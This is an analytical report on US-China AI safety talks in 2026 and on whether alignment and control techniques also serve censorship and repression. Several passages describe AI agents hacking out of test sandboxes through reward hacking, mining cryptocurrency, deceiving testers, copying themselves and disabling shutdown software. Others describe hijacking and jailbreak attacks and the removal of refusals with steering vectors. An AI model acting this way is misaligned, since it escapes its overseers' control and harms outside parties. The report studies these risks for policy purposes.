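# Does helping a rival autocracy keep its AI controllable also strengthen its repression?

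## What does it mean to help a rival keep its AI controllable?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold official talks on the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence, and to open a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The two countries are competing to build the world's most powerful AI systems. An accident with one country's system could do damage in the other, so each government has some reason to want the other's systems to stay under human control. But China is an autocracy. Its citizens cannot vote their rulers out, and the state watches, censors and detains people to keep opposition from forming. An AI system that reliably follows orders would be useful for that work, so an American official who helps China keep its AI under control may also be helping the Chinese state repress its people. This report asks how far that is true, and for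 which kinds of help.

### The 2026 talks

The talks grew out of a narrower worry. At the presidents' Beijing summit in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would set up a protocol of best practices to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. On 20 September he went further and proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The proposal did not cover export controls on advanced chips, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Bessent leads the dialogue for the United States and Vice Premier He Lifeng for China. Their teams had already held a first session during that week's trade consultations, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry statement carried in Global Times'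 *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington a few days later produced the only written commitments so far. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026) compares the two governments' texts, which are nearly identical. Both include a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", a next exchange in or by November, and a communication channel for incidents. The White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where China's State Council wrote "AI", because Donald Trump prefers that name for the whole technology. The presidents' own remarks differed more. Xi said at the White House that AI development should be "always under human control", while Trump had said beforehand that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", as Hindustan Times reported in *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*.

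Most of what is known about the dialogue's agenda comes from Bessent. He has mentioned procedures for dealing with autonomous AI agents that nobody can control and with the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. He gave his fullest account on 10 November, in a speech released by the Treasury and summarised in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. The second item matters most here because the recipient can use a practice for keeping people in command of AI at home, whereas a warning that something has gone wrong only informs it of a danger.

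Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that no major military operation should start without a person involved, according to the Straits Times article *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The evidence for this understanding is thinner than for the September texts, because no written statement released after the talks included it, as VOA noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In its own account, China's Foreign Ministry said the two countries should ensure that AI stays under human control, but named no military limits, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The same article describes a narrower precedent from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed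 that decisions to use nuclear weapons must remain with people.

By late November 2026 the two governments had committed in writing to talk and to warn each other. One of them also expected to exchange methods, and one had reported an oral understanding about war. Neither had announced any discussion of what a state may do with AI to its own citizens. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power, The Straits Times reported. American policy is now to slow the growth of China's AI capabilities while offering some help with keeping them under control.

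### What the terms mean

*Controllability* is the degree to which an AI system does what its operator directs and the operator can correct or stop it. A translation system that a ministry can switch off halfway through a document, and retrain after a mistake, is highly controllable. An AI agent that keeps buying shares after its owner tells it to stop is much less so. The *operator* is whoever holds authority over the system, such as a company, a ministry, a police force or a ruler. If a city police force rents a face-recognition system and decides whose faces go on the watchlist, the force is the operator, even though a private firm wrote the software.

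*Alignment* here means training and design meant to make an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, whatever those goals are, though the word has looser uses, some of which imply good values. By this definition, alignment succeeds when a chatbot trained to give patients accurate medical advice does so, and also when a chatbot trained to praise the government does so. Alignment and controllability usually go together, but a system can have one without the other. A system that manages a power grid might pursue exactly the goal its developers gave it, keeping the lights on, and for that reason resist an engineer who tries to shut it down.

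*Loss of control* occurs when an AI system acts against its operator's intentions and nobody can readily stop it. For example, a software agent told to probe one company's network for weaknesses might break into several others and copy itself to new machines faster than its engineers can shut down the old ones. An ordinary fault, such as a chatbot giving the wrong train time, is not loss of control, because the operator can fix the fault or turn the chatbot off.

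Repression also differs from entrenchment. *Repression* is a government's use of surveillance, censorship, detention or force to prevent or punish opposition, as when police detain a lawyer for representing protesters. A ruler or regime is *entrenched* when it is so secure that its removal or reform is very unlikely for a long time. A regime would be entrenched if, for decades, it could identify everyone who tried to organise opposition before they held a second meeting. Many repressive governments have not been entrenched. East Germany had one of the densest networks of informers in history, yet its regime collapsed within months in 1989. Help that makes a regime somewhat more repressive is bad, but help that entrenches it would be far worse, and an argument that help does the first does not establish that it does the second.

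### Three questions inside "human control"

Washington and Beijing can both endorse "human control of AI" partly because the phrase combines three separate questions: whether the system obeys, whom it obeys, and what that person is allowed to order.

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a county police bureau in an autocracy wants advance notice of petitioners, people who travel to the capital to complain about local officials. It sets up a model that reads train bookings, private messages and old letters of complaint, and instructs it to flag every resident who seems likely to set out before an important political meeting. The model flags everyone who fits that description and no one else, records its reasons, and stops when an officer tells it to. An officer reads each flag before police visit anyone. The system would pass any test of obedience, and human judgment directs it throughout,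 yet the police use it to stop a woman from traveling to complain that the county took her land.

A safety engineer who looked only for malfunctions would find none in this case. The trouble lies in the answers to the other two questions. The system obeys the police, and the police are allowed to order it to find people whose only offence is to complain. The same model, used by a similar bureau, would probably do less harm in a country where a judge could forbid the search and a newspaper could report it, though it would still do some. It would be just as obedient there, but its operator would face more limits.

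Officials within an autocracy can also disagree about whom a system should obey. If the bureau chief starts using the model to watch his rivals in the county government, it still follows its operator's instructions exactly, but the central government would now consider it out of control. Rulers worried about subordinates having powerful tools long before AI existed, which is one reason governments put coded locks on nuclear weapons.

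Limits on what the operator may order usually come from outside the model, through courts, legislatures or company rules. Developers can also build some limits into the model through refusal training, which teaches it to decline certain kinds of request. A model trained this way might refuse to flag petitioners for the police bureau. That would make it less controllable for the bureau but better for the petitioners. Anyone who wants "safe" AI therefore has to say whether it should always do what the operator asks or sometimes refuse.

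The Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent reported it, mainly concerns whether machines act without people, and it leaves much of even that unsettled. Centrum.cz raises the question of whether a commander could approve an operation as a whole or a person must confirm each strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. A person can therefore be involved in a decision without really making it. Even if the two armies settled all of this well, the agreement would not restrict what a commander could order a perfectly obedient system to do.

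Bessent told a House committee that "it does matter whether the good guys or the bad guys have this," Yeni Şafak reported in *US balancing AI innovation and safety in race with China*. He added that it mattered a great deal to him as the person who manages relations with China on AI. He was talking about who leads in the technology, but his point applies at least as strongly to the practices he expects to exchange, because a method for keeping human judgment in command works for whoever is in charge.

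### What help could consist of

"Help" covers things as different as a telephone call and a training method. The main forms, roughly in order of how much usable technique changes hands, are these:

- Incident warnings. One government tells the other that a model has escaped its operator's control or that an attack is under way. The September agreement provides for a channel of this kind.
- Procedures for a crisis, such as who answers the call, what information each side provides, and what each side does while the facts are still unclear.
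- Mutual pledges, like the 2024 statement on nuclear decisions or the reported understanding on military operations. These convey an undertaking and perhaps some reassurance, but no method.
- Security practices that keep powerful models away from thieves, criminals and terrorists, which was the subject in May.
- Testing methods: ways to find out before release whether a model can help build a weapon, or whether it behaves differently when it detects a test. Bessent named testing before release as a subject for exchange. The help could stop at a description of a method, or it could extend to the test questions, the software and the results.
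- Tools for supervising a system in use, for example software that watches what an AI agent does, holds risky actions until a person approves them, and shuts the agent down if it strays.
- Training techniques that shape what a model does in the first place. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to produce answers that human raters, or a model of those raters, score highly. Refusal training belongs here too.

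No public account of the talks shows the United States offering training techniques. But "best practices" is a broad phrase. A practice for keeping people in command could be a rule about who signs an order, or it could be supervising software.

Some technology also reaches rivals without any government deciding to share it. Researchers publish methods, and companies release models that anyone can download. According to Yeni Şafak, Bessent has accused Chinese developers of distilling American models (training their own models on the outputs of American ones), which he called "a polite scientific word for steal". If a technique has already reached China by one of these routes, formally offering it adds little. The order of the list does not show which forms of help do much for safety and little for repression.

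### The worry as an argument

People who are uneasy about such help tend to express the unease in general terms. Its underlying structure is fairly simple:

1. Control techniques make an AI system more likely to do what its operator directs.
2. In an autocracy the operator is the regime, or somebody the regime can command.
3. The more reliably an AI system does what the regime directs, the more useful it is for repression.
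4. Help from outside makes the regime's AI systems more obedient than they would otherwise be.

Therefore, help from outside with controlling AI strengthens the regime's repression.

The conclusion follows if a repressive regime will use whatever helps it repress people, which few would dispute about China. The premises are easier to dispute. Premise 1 is close to true by definition for a technique like RLHF when the operator chooses what the raters reward. It is less clear for refusal training, which can make a model refuse its operator's requests. Premise 2 fits a police ministry better than a private company with customers abroad, and it ignores officials who serve themselves. One objection to premise 3 is that a regime can frighten people well enough with an unreliable system, since false accusations also make people keep quiet. Premise 4 is a claim about what would have happened without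 the help. A regime with skilled engineers and a strong wish to be obeyed may make its AI controllable on its own, in which case the outside help adds little even if the technique is powerful.

The argument may also equivocate, because "control techniques" in premise 1 suggests training methods and supervising software, while "help from outside" in premise 4 could mean anything on the list above. An incident warning does not make any Chinese model more obedient to anyone, so premise 4 is false for warnings and the argument fails there, though it may succeed for training techniques. It therefore makes sense to run the argument separately for each form of help and see which premise fails, if any. None of the four premises is secure enough to assume, so each is tested separately below.

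Even a sound version of the argument would show that help increases repression but not by how much. A government could accept every premise and still help because it feared a runaway system more than a better-equipped police force. Whether that would be reasonable depends first on what other countries stand to gain when a rival's AI stays under control.

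## What do other countries gain if a rival's AI stays under human control?

A failure of Chinese AI could harm people abroad in at least four ways. An AI agent might attack foreign networks without instructions, a military system might start a crisis, criminals might use a model to make weapons, and a very capable system might escape its operator. Better control would prevent much of the harm in some of these cases and almost none in others. It would not prevent an attack that the Chinese government orders, because the agent would be doing what its operator intended.

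Rivals have worked together on cross-border dangers before. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives the example of US-Chinese agreements to fight money laundering through cryptocurrency, a problem that neither government could manage alone. Rivals could have similar reasons to cooperate on AI accidents, but the reasons are much stronger for some kinds of accidents than for others.

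### How a failure could cross the border

Other countries benefit most clearly when control prevents attacks that nobody ordered. Suppose a software company in Hangzhou gives an agent a hard programming test, and the agent discovers that the answers are on a server in Singapore and breaks in to get them. Nobody in China wanted the break-in, and the company would have stopped it if it could, so making the agent controllable would protect the Singaporeans.

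American systems have already failed in this way. *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* (Colville; Homeland Security Newswire) reports that in 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked their way out of a closed test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. It also reports that OpenAI later apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry for agents that had accessed government websites without authorization. OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face attack largely to *reward hacking*, in which an agent finds an unintended way to score well on a task instead of doing the task. Chinese agents do this too, and in June a team at Alibaba concluded that reward hacking was an unavoidable result of training a system hard towards an imperfect goal.

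No Chinese laboratory has reported a comparable break-in. Colville found that the laboratories' technical papers describe agents exploiting network access they already had, and sometimes crashing internal systems, but never breaking out of a properly secured environment. The AZB's *Chinese AI Agents Show Deception and Safety Risks in Tests* reports that researchers developing ROME, an agent linked to Alibaba, found it had connected to an outside machine and diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency before security systems stopped it. The lack of reports of anything worse is only weakly reassuring, because Chinese rules require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public.

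Military accidents are harder to prevent by control alone. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) includes crises caused by failing autonomous weapons among the risks that may call for cooperation. A Chinese drone boat near the Philippines might, for example, mistake a coastguard ship's turn for an attack and prepare to fire. If the boat needs an officer's approval, the officer can prevent the shot. But control does not correct bad information, so if the boat wrongly reports that the coastguard ship has already fired, the officer may approve return fire and a crisis may begin with a person in command throughout. Control may also have a small drawback, since Manila would find it harder to believe that a shot from a boat known for its reliability was an accident.

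Criminals and terrorists pose a different problem, because a model that helps them may be doing just what its operator wants. Many Chinese developers publish their models' *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download a model, run it and become its operator. If that person wants to design a pathogen, a highly controllable model increases the danger. Other countries would be better protected if the model refused, or if its developer did not publish dangerous models at all. Refusals offer limited protection once the weights are public, because people who download a model can alter it, as critics pointed out in CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*.

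Published models are only slightly behind closed ones in the danger they pose. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as a closed American model from February. Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed Chinese institution, tested 18 models in July 2025 and found biological and chemical risks in most of them, according to QOSHE's *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), an essay from *Foreign Affairs*.

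Other countries have most to gain from preventing loss of control over a very capable system. When a system misbehaves but still has an operator, foreign governments can threaten or bargain with the operator. If the system has copied itself to servers in a dozen countries and its makers cannot stop it, there is nobody to bargain with, and the damage has no obvious limit. Controllability prevents this by definition, but it leaves the Chinese government with a very capable system that follows its orders, which other countries may fear for different reasons.

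So far there are warning signs of such a failure but no confirmed case in China. According to The Straits Times' *China’s AI agents can lie and scheme*, Reuters examined more than 200 documents and identified at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or tested their limits. Most were controlled experiments, and many of the researchers had set out to provoke failures. Reuters found no evidence that any agent had independently escaped to the wider internet or evaded shutdown. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), a summary in an international incident database, describes a Chinese model reaching the internet through a configuration flaw during British tests. But an AI system wrote the summary, and an agent that finds a gap its testers left open is less alarming than one that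 breaks through a secure barrier.

The most useful Chinese evidence comes from Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group that tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October 2026. After a warning that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, but in only 2% when its instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. A simple instruction can evidently make a large difference, at least in today's models. However, this model often appeared to recognise that it was being tested, and it might behave differently elsewhere. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an American non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, told Reuters that the Chinese examples were not particularly dangerous at current capability levels, but he expected misbehaviour to become harder to deal with as agents improved.

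### What security tests of Chinese models found

The best-known figures on the weakness of Chinese models come from the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which on 30 September 2025 published a comparison of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American models from OpenAI and Anthropic. One part tested *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in material that an agent reads while it works, such as an email or a website. In a simulated environment, agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, followed such instructions 12 times as often on average as agents using leading US models. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over users' login details. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* reports that in one task the DeepSeek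 agent tried to send out two-factor security codes in 37% of tests, against 4% for US models.

CAISI also tested *jailbreaking*, which means wording a request to get around a model's training to refuse. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the US models complied with 8%. These results measure something different from the hijacking results, though people often cite the two together. Better controllability would help against hijacking, because hijacking takes an agent away from its operator. But jailbreaking gives a user something the developer wanted the model to withhold, so a model that was more obedient to its user would do worse.

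There are two reasons to read the DeepSeek figures cautiously. CAISI ran the published models on its own machines, so the tests left out any extra filters in DeepSeek's online service. The announcement also quoted the Commerce Secretary saying that reliance on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted", a statement a neutral laboratory would not usually include with its results. But CAISI has since reported much better results for another Chinese model, so bias is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

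That model was GLM-5.2, which CAISI evaluated in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The testers hid 31 publicly available hijacking attacks in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none succeeded. CAISI then used software to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models did, but not for as long as the closed American ones. Z.ai reached this standard before the autumn talks began, which suggests that Chinese developers can close much of the gap in resistance to hijacking without help from American officials.

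The newer results on misuse are worse. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks on browser software and avoided openly malicious wording. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did. Later in July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that safeguards had not stopped Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, from attempting offensive cyber operations. In one of ten attempts, the model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, so the result does not show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

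Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, did not refuse any of the offensive cyber tasks that the security firm Irregular gave it, and completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. In separate tests, it repeatedly reproduced code from memory after Irregular told it not to. The same model can therefore comply too readily with attackers and also fail to follow ordinary instructions.

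On these results, the best Chinese models now seem to lag more in refusing dangerous requests than in resisting hijackers, which limits what other countries can gain from making those models more controllable. Part of the problem is also that Chinese companies more often choose to publish their strongest models for download, while OpenAI and Anthropic mostly keep theirs on servers they control, where they can block a suspicious user. Sharing a control technique with Z.ai would not let it block someone who had already downloaded its model.

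### Could safer AI cause more accidents?

Even where a technique makes each use of AI safer, the total danger may rise because of *risk compensation*, in which people take greater risks because a safety measure has made each risk smaller. For example, a driver with better brakes may drive faster. RAND applied this idea to China in January 2025, arguing that Chinese organisations would be more likely to use AI in critical civilian and military systems if it became more robust and controllable. At present, a general who does not trust an AI targeting system may not deploy it, and a power company may keep human operators for the same reason. Their distrust protects foreigners as well as Chinese citizens, and outside help in making AI controllable could remove it.

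RAND describes three ways in which helping China make its AI safer could leave the United States worse off. China's armed forces might adopt systems that were somewhat safer but still unreliable, and one of those systems might start a crisis. Civilian systems might spread so widely that an accident reached beyond China's borders. And China might become a more formidable competitor even if nothing went wrong. American officials similarly feared that nuclear locks might encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness. Bucknall and colleagues note that developers can use advances in safety to make a system more suitable for deployment.

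Outside help that makes an AI agent safer can still lead to more failures overall if use of the agent grows enough. Suppose Chinese organisations use a certain kind of agent 10,000 times a year and it fails dangerously once in every 1,000 uses, which gives ten expected failures a year. If outside help halves the failure rate to one in 2,000, but the agent's new reputation for safety triples its use to 30,000, expected failures rise to 15 a year.

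More generally, expected harm is the number of uses, multiplied by the chance that each fails, multiplied by the average harm of a failure. If help multiplies these three quantities by *k*, *r* and *s*, expected harm changes by a factor of *k* × *r* × *s*. In the example, that is 3 × ½ × 1, or 1.5. If the AI also moved into riskier roles, where each failure did twice as much damage, *s* would be 2 and expected harm would triple. Large improvements are harder to cancel out than small ones. If a technique cut the failure rate to a tenth and failures became no more harmful, use would have to grow more than tenfold before expected harm increased.

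One reply is that China may deploy the systems anyway. The objection assumes that help *causes* the extra use. If competition with the United States would have tripled use regardless, the comparison looks quite different:

| Situation | Uses per year | Failure rate | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help, use stays the same | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| No help, use triples anyway | 30,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 30 |
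| Help, use triples | 30,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 15 |

Help adds five failures if the alternative was the first row, and prevents 15 if it was the second.

Some evidence suggests that safety problems do not limit ordinary use much. CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, even though the models did badly in its security tests. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash became the most-used model on OpenRouter, an online marketplace for AI models, in the week after its release, before Fangcun had finished testing it. Z.ai did delay the release of GLM-5.3 for safety work, but only by about two weeks.

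However, these figures mostly reflect software developers choosing a cheap tool. A navy deciding whether to let a boat fire by itself has more to lose from a malfunction and may be more willing to wait. The reply that a rival would deploy its AI anyway seems fairly strong for commercial AI but weaker for weapons, where RAND's objection matters most.

Another reply is that some failures are too large to offset. The benefits of wider use might make up for an increase from 10 to 15 minor software accidents, but nothing would make up for a runaway system that disabled power grids on several continents. For a disaster of that size, the chance of even one occurrence matters most, and only a few systems are likely to be capable of causing one. If China were going to build one such system, with a 10% chance of escaping control, help that cut the chance to 5% would be enormously valuable to everyone.

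But the size of the disaster alone does not answer the objection. If the help encouraged China to build three such systems instead of one, each with an independent 5% chance of escaping, the chance of at least one escape would be about 14%, which is higher than before. The reply works only if the number of very capable systems depends mainly on factors other than confidence in their safety, such as the supply of chips and electricity. That is plausible, but help might still persuade Chinese leaders to build a dangerous system sooner.

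Both replies also depend on whether people's confidence in AI's safety is justified. Organisations expand their use of AI when they believe it is safe, but accidents depend on how safe it really is. A technique that makes a system look dependable in everyday work but fails in an emergency encourages the risk-taking that RAND fears. A good test can discourage it by giving a cautious official a reason to reject a system. For example, a Chinese power company that read Fangcun's results might hesitate to put the DeepSeek model in charge of a substation.

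Neither reply addresses RAND's concern about a more formidable China. A reliable fleet of military drones would threaten China's opponents because it did not malfunction, and a count of accidents would leave out that threat. RAND accepts that Chinese researchers will probably discover most of the same techniques eventually, but argues that even a few months' lead could be important. This gives the United States a reason to be slower to share techniques that improve the reliability of Chinese drones than techniques that make a runaway system easier to stop, although in practice the same technique may do both.

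## Do the techniques that make AI safe also make it a better censor?

The worry about helping a rival assumes that control techniques make AI more obedient to its operator. Censorship is a good test of that assumption, because censors and safety engineers both want a chatbot to withhold some information from its users. An engineer may want it to withhold instructions for making nerve gas, while a censor may want it to withhold the fact that the Chinese army killed protesters in the streets around Tiananmen Square in Beijing in June 1989. If the same techniques work for both, teaching a rival about AI safety also teaches it how to censor.

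Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* that the techniques that make AI safe also make it a better censor. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, chose their position paper for a talk in July 2026. They consider alignment methods dual use because the methods don't specify whose intentions a model should follow. In their view, governments and companies already use these methods for censorship, which withholds information, and for manipulation, which distorts it. They call a use "misuse" only if it violates internationally recognised human rights or serves a few powerful people at the users' expense, which excludes honest disagreements about, for example, where free speech ends and hate speech begins.

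Their classification orders the methods by when they are applied to a model. Filtering the training data changes a model most deeply, but it takes enormous computing power and access to the whole training process. Further training of an existing model costs much less and has lasting effects, though someone else can undo them with more training. Instructions and filters added while the model is running cost very little and take moments to change, but they leave the model's knowledge unchanged. The classification omits two other methods that raise the same question, removing knowledge from a trained model and adjusting its internal workings.

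### Choosing what a model reads

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a large collection of text. Before training, developers filter the collection using lists of banned words and websites, along with *classifiers*, smaller models that sort text into categories. A developer worried about biological weapons could leave out papers on making viruses more contagious. A model that was not trained on those papers will have trouble explaining the method, although a user can still paste a paper into the conversation.

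A censor can leave out other subjects in the same way. Ball and Hackemann cite a 2024 Financial Times article on how Chinese AI companies remove "problematic" material and compile keywords that offend "core socialist values". A national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), now bars companies from using a source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy". That category includes obscenity, ethnic discrimination and leaked trade secrets, which most people would support filtering, but the same filter also covers incitement to subvert state power, which many would not support filtering.

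Governments can add training text as well as remove it. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes an experiment published in Nature. The researchers took Llama 2, an open model from Meta trained on little or no Chinese state media, and trained it further on 6,400 news items that the Chinese state had scripted. The retrained model's answers were more favorable to Beijing than the original's nearly 80% of the time. After training on 64,000 items, it described China as democratic, where the original had called it an autocracy.

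The same researchers found signs that American models had already absorbed some of this material. In 84% of comparisons, GPT-4o described Chinese leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. The Chinese government had spent decades deciding what appeared on the Chinese-language internet, and developers elsewhere then collected the result as training data, so Beijing could influence GPT-4o without controlling it. Part of a censor's influence on AI therefore does not depend on alignment research.

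### Teaching a model which answers people prefer

RLHF begins with people comparing answers. A rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. From many such choices, developers train a *reward model*, which gives every answer a numerical score, *r*. A standard formula converts two scores into the chance that a rater would prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

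If answers A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is one half. If A scores two points higher, the chance is about 88%. Developers adjust the reward model until its predictions fit the raters' choices. They then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for straying too far from how it wrote before.

The raters alone determine which answers count as good under the formula. If they prefer honest, harmless answers, the chatbot will tend to give them. If a ministry picks the raters and tells them to prefer the official account of Tibet, the same code will produce a chatbot that tends to give that account. The Chinese standard gives the state some influence over these ratings. People who label training data must pass an assessment that covers the relevant laws, and a reviewer must approve every example they label for safety. A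 hospital would want similar checks on the people who train a medical chatbot.

Some developers rely on written rules instead of raters. In Anthropic's "Constitutional AI", a model criticises and revises its own answers against a list of principles, while OpenAI's "deliberative alignment" trains a model to reason about a policy before it answers. Ball and Hackemann think such methods give a censor more flexibility, because rewriting a document is easier than collecting thousands of new preferences. In May 2024 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), revealed plans for a chatbot that would follow political guidelines including Xi Jinping's political philosophy.

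### Two requests and one way of refusing

The overlap is easiest to see in refusal training. A developer might want a model to refuse to say how many people soldiers killed in Beijing in June 1989, or to refuse to give the steps for making a dangerous pathogen. A common method for either is to have a capable model write examples of good refusals and then train the target model on them. In *RealSafe-R1* (2025), researchers gave the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 explicit instructions about when to refuse, collected 15,000 of its responses with the reasoning behind them, and used these to train smaller models. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues used only about 1,000 examples, based on written safety policies.

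Here is how the two requests might pass through such a process:

| Step | Pathogen | Tiananmen |
|---|---|---|
| Write a rule | Refuse help with biological weapons | Refuse discussion of the 1989 killings |
| Write an example | A model reasons that the request breaks the rule, then declines | A model reasons that the request breaks the rule, then declines |
| Add a nearby question that the model should answer | How do vaccines work? | How large is Tiananmen Square? |
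| Train | Make the refusal more probable | Make the refusal more probable |
| Test | Try new wordings of the request | Try new wordings of the request |

During training, the software measures the probability the model assigned to each word of the example, then adjusts the model to make that word more likely. The calculation is the same for both columns. A developer who wanted the model to discuss 1989 frankly would only need to change the rule and replace the refusal with a truthful answer.

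The same techniques may work less well for censorship than for safety. Political subjects have unclear boundaries, and Chinese internet users have long avoided filters by calling 4 June "May 35th". The history of 1989 also appears in biographies, novels and accounts of Hong Kong politics, so a model can reveal it while answering a question about something else. But safety engineers also have to deal with disguised requests and harmless-looking questions, and better ways of handling them would probably help a censor.

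A Chinese project has already used the same training to teach a model both political and other refusals. In September 2025 Huawei and Zhejiang University announced DeepSeek-R1-Safe, an altered version of DeepSeek's openly available R1 model. DeepSeek apparently had no part in the work. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, Huawei used 1,000 of its own AI chips and said the model was "nearly 100 percent successful" against common harms, including toxic speech, incitement to crime and "politically sensitive content". Jackson (2025), in *Huawei Unveils ‘Safe’ DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Content Rules*, counts 14 kinds of threat and reports that the developers released the model openly on GitHub and other sites.

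Huawei's success rate fell to 40% when testers disguised their requests, for example as role-play or in code. The company put overall defence at 83%, which it said was 8% to 15% better than similar models, while reducing performance by less than 1%. All of these figures are Huawei's own, and they combine political questions with requests that almost any developer would refuse, so they do not measure how well the model censors. Grouping the two together does show that the developers saw political content as one more category for the model to refuse.

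### Changing a model after training

*Unlearning* is meant to remove knowledge from a trained model. Engineers assemble one set of texts covering the knowledge to remove and another covering the knowledge to keep, then adjust the model until it performs badly on the first set but still does well on the second. The safety purpose is clearest for models that a company plans to publish. If unlearning has removed the knowledge of how to make a pathogen more deadly, a criminal who downloads the model and strips out its refusals gains less.

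Censors could hypothetically use unlearning to remove a chatbot's knowledge of the 1989 killings, so that no prompt could draw it out. China's standard mentions unlearning only once, as a way to deal with *backdoors*, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Unlearning would also be an awkward way to censor a famous event. Knowledge of 1989 is closely connected to knowledge of Deng Xiaoping, Western sanctions and much else that Chinese officials want a model to discuss competently. It is also hard to tell whether a model has lost a piece of knowledge or has only stopped repeating it.

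Another approach adjusts a model's *internal representations*, the long lists of numbers into which it converts text. Researchers can record these numbers while a model reads harmful requests and harmless ones, average each set, and subtract one average from the other. The difference, *v*, is a direction that roughly corresponds to harmfulness. While the model is running, they can replace its internal state *h* with *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets the strength of the change. Depending on the sign of *α*, this may make the model refuse more often or make it comply. Safety researchers hope to use such methods to make models more honest or to notice when a model is about to do something dangerous.

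A censor could instead record the model's internal state as it processes official and critical accounts of the Communist Party, then push that state towards the official ones. Again, no censor is known to do this. The same technique could also weaken censorship, because anyone who can run a censored model on their own computer can look for the direction in its internal state linked to political refusals and subtract it.

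### Filters and hidden instructions

The simplest controls are filters, which don't change the model itself. An input filter checks a question before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the answer before it reaches the user. Companies use these filters to catch bomb-making instructions that a user has coaxed out of a model despite its training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports tests by DeepSeek's engineers in which R1 was moderately safe on its own and much safer with a separate risk control system.

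Financial Times journalists watched the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi and then replace it with a refusal, presumably because the finished text had set off a political filter. China's standard calls for a library of at least 10,000 keywords that companies should update every week. Even a model that runs on a phone must come with a keyword library and keep safety logs.

Hidden instructions, which developers call *system prompts*, take even less work to use. Ball and Hackemann's main example is American. After Elon Musk promised to "fix" answers he disliked from Grok, his company's chatbot, it began to promote his political views, apparently because of changes to its system prompt. Grok also praised Hitler after it was instructed to be more "politically incorrect". A propagandist who wanted to push one message without embarrassing side effects like this would have good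 reason to want better alignment.

### What China means by a safe model

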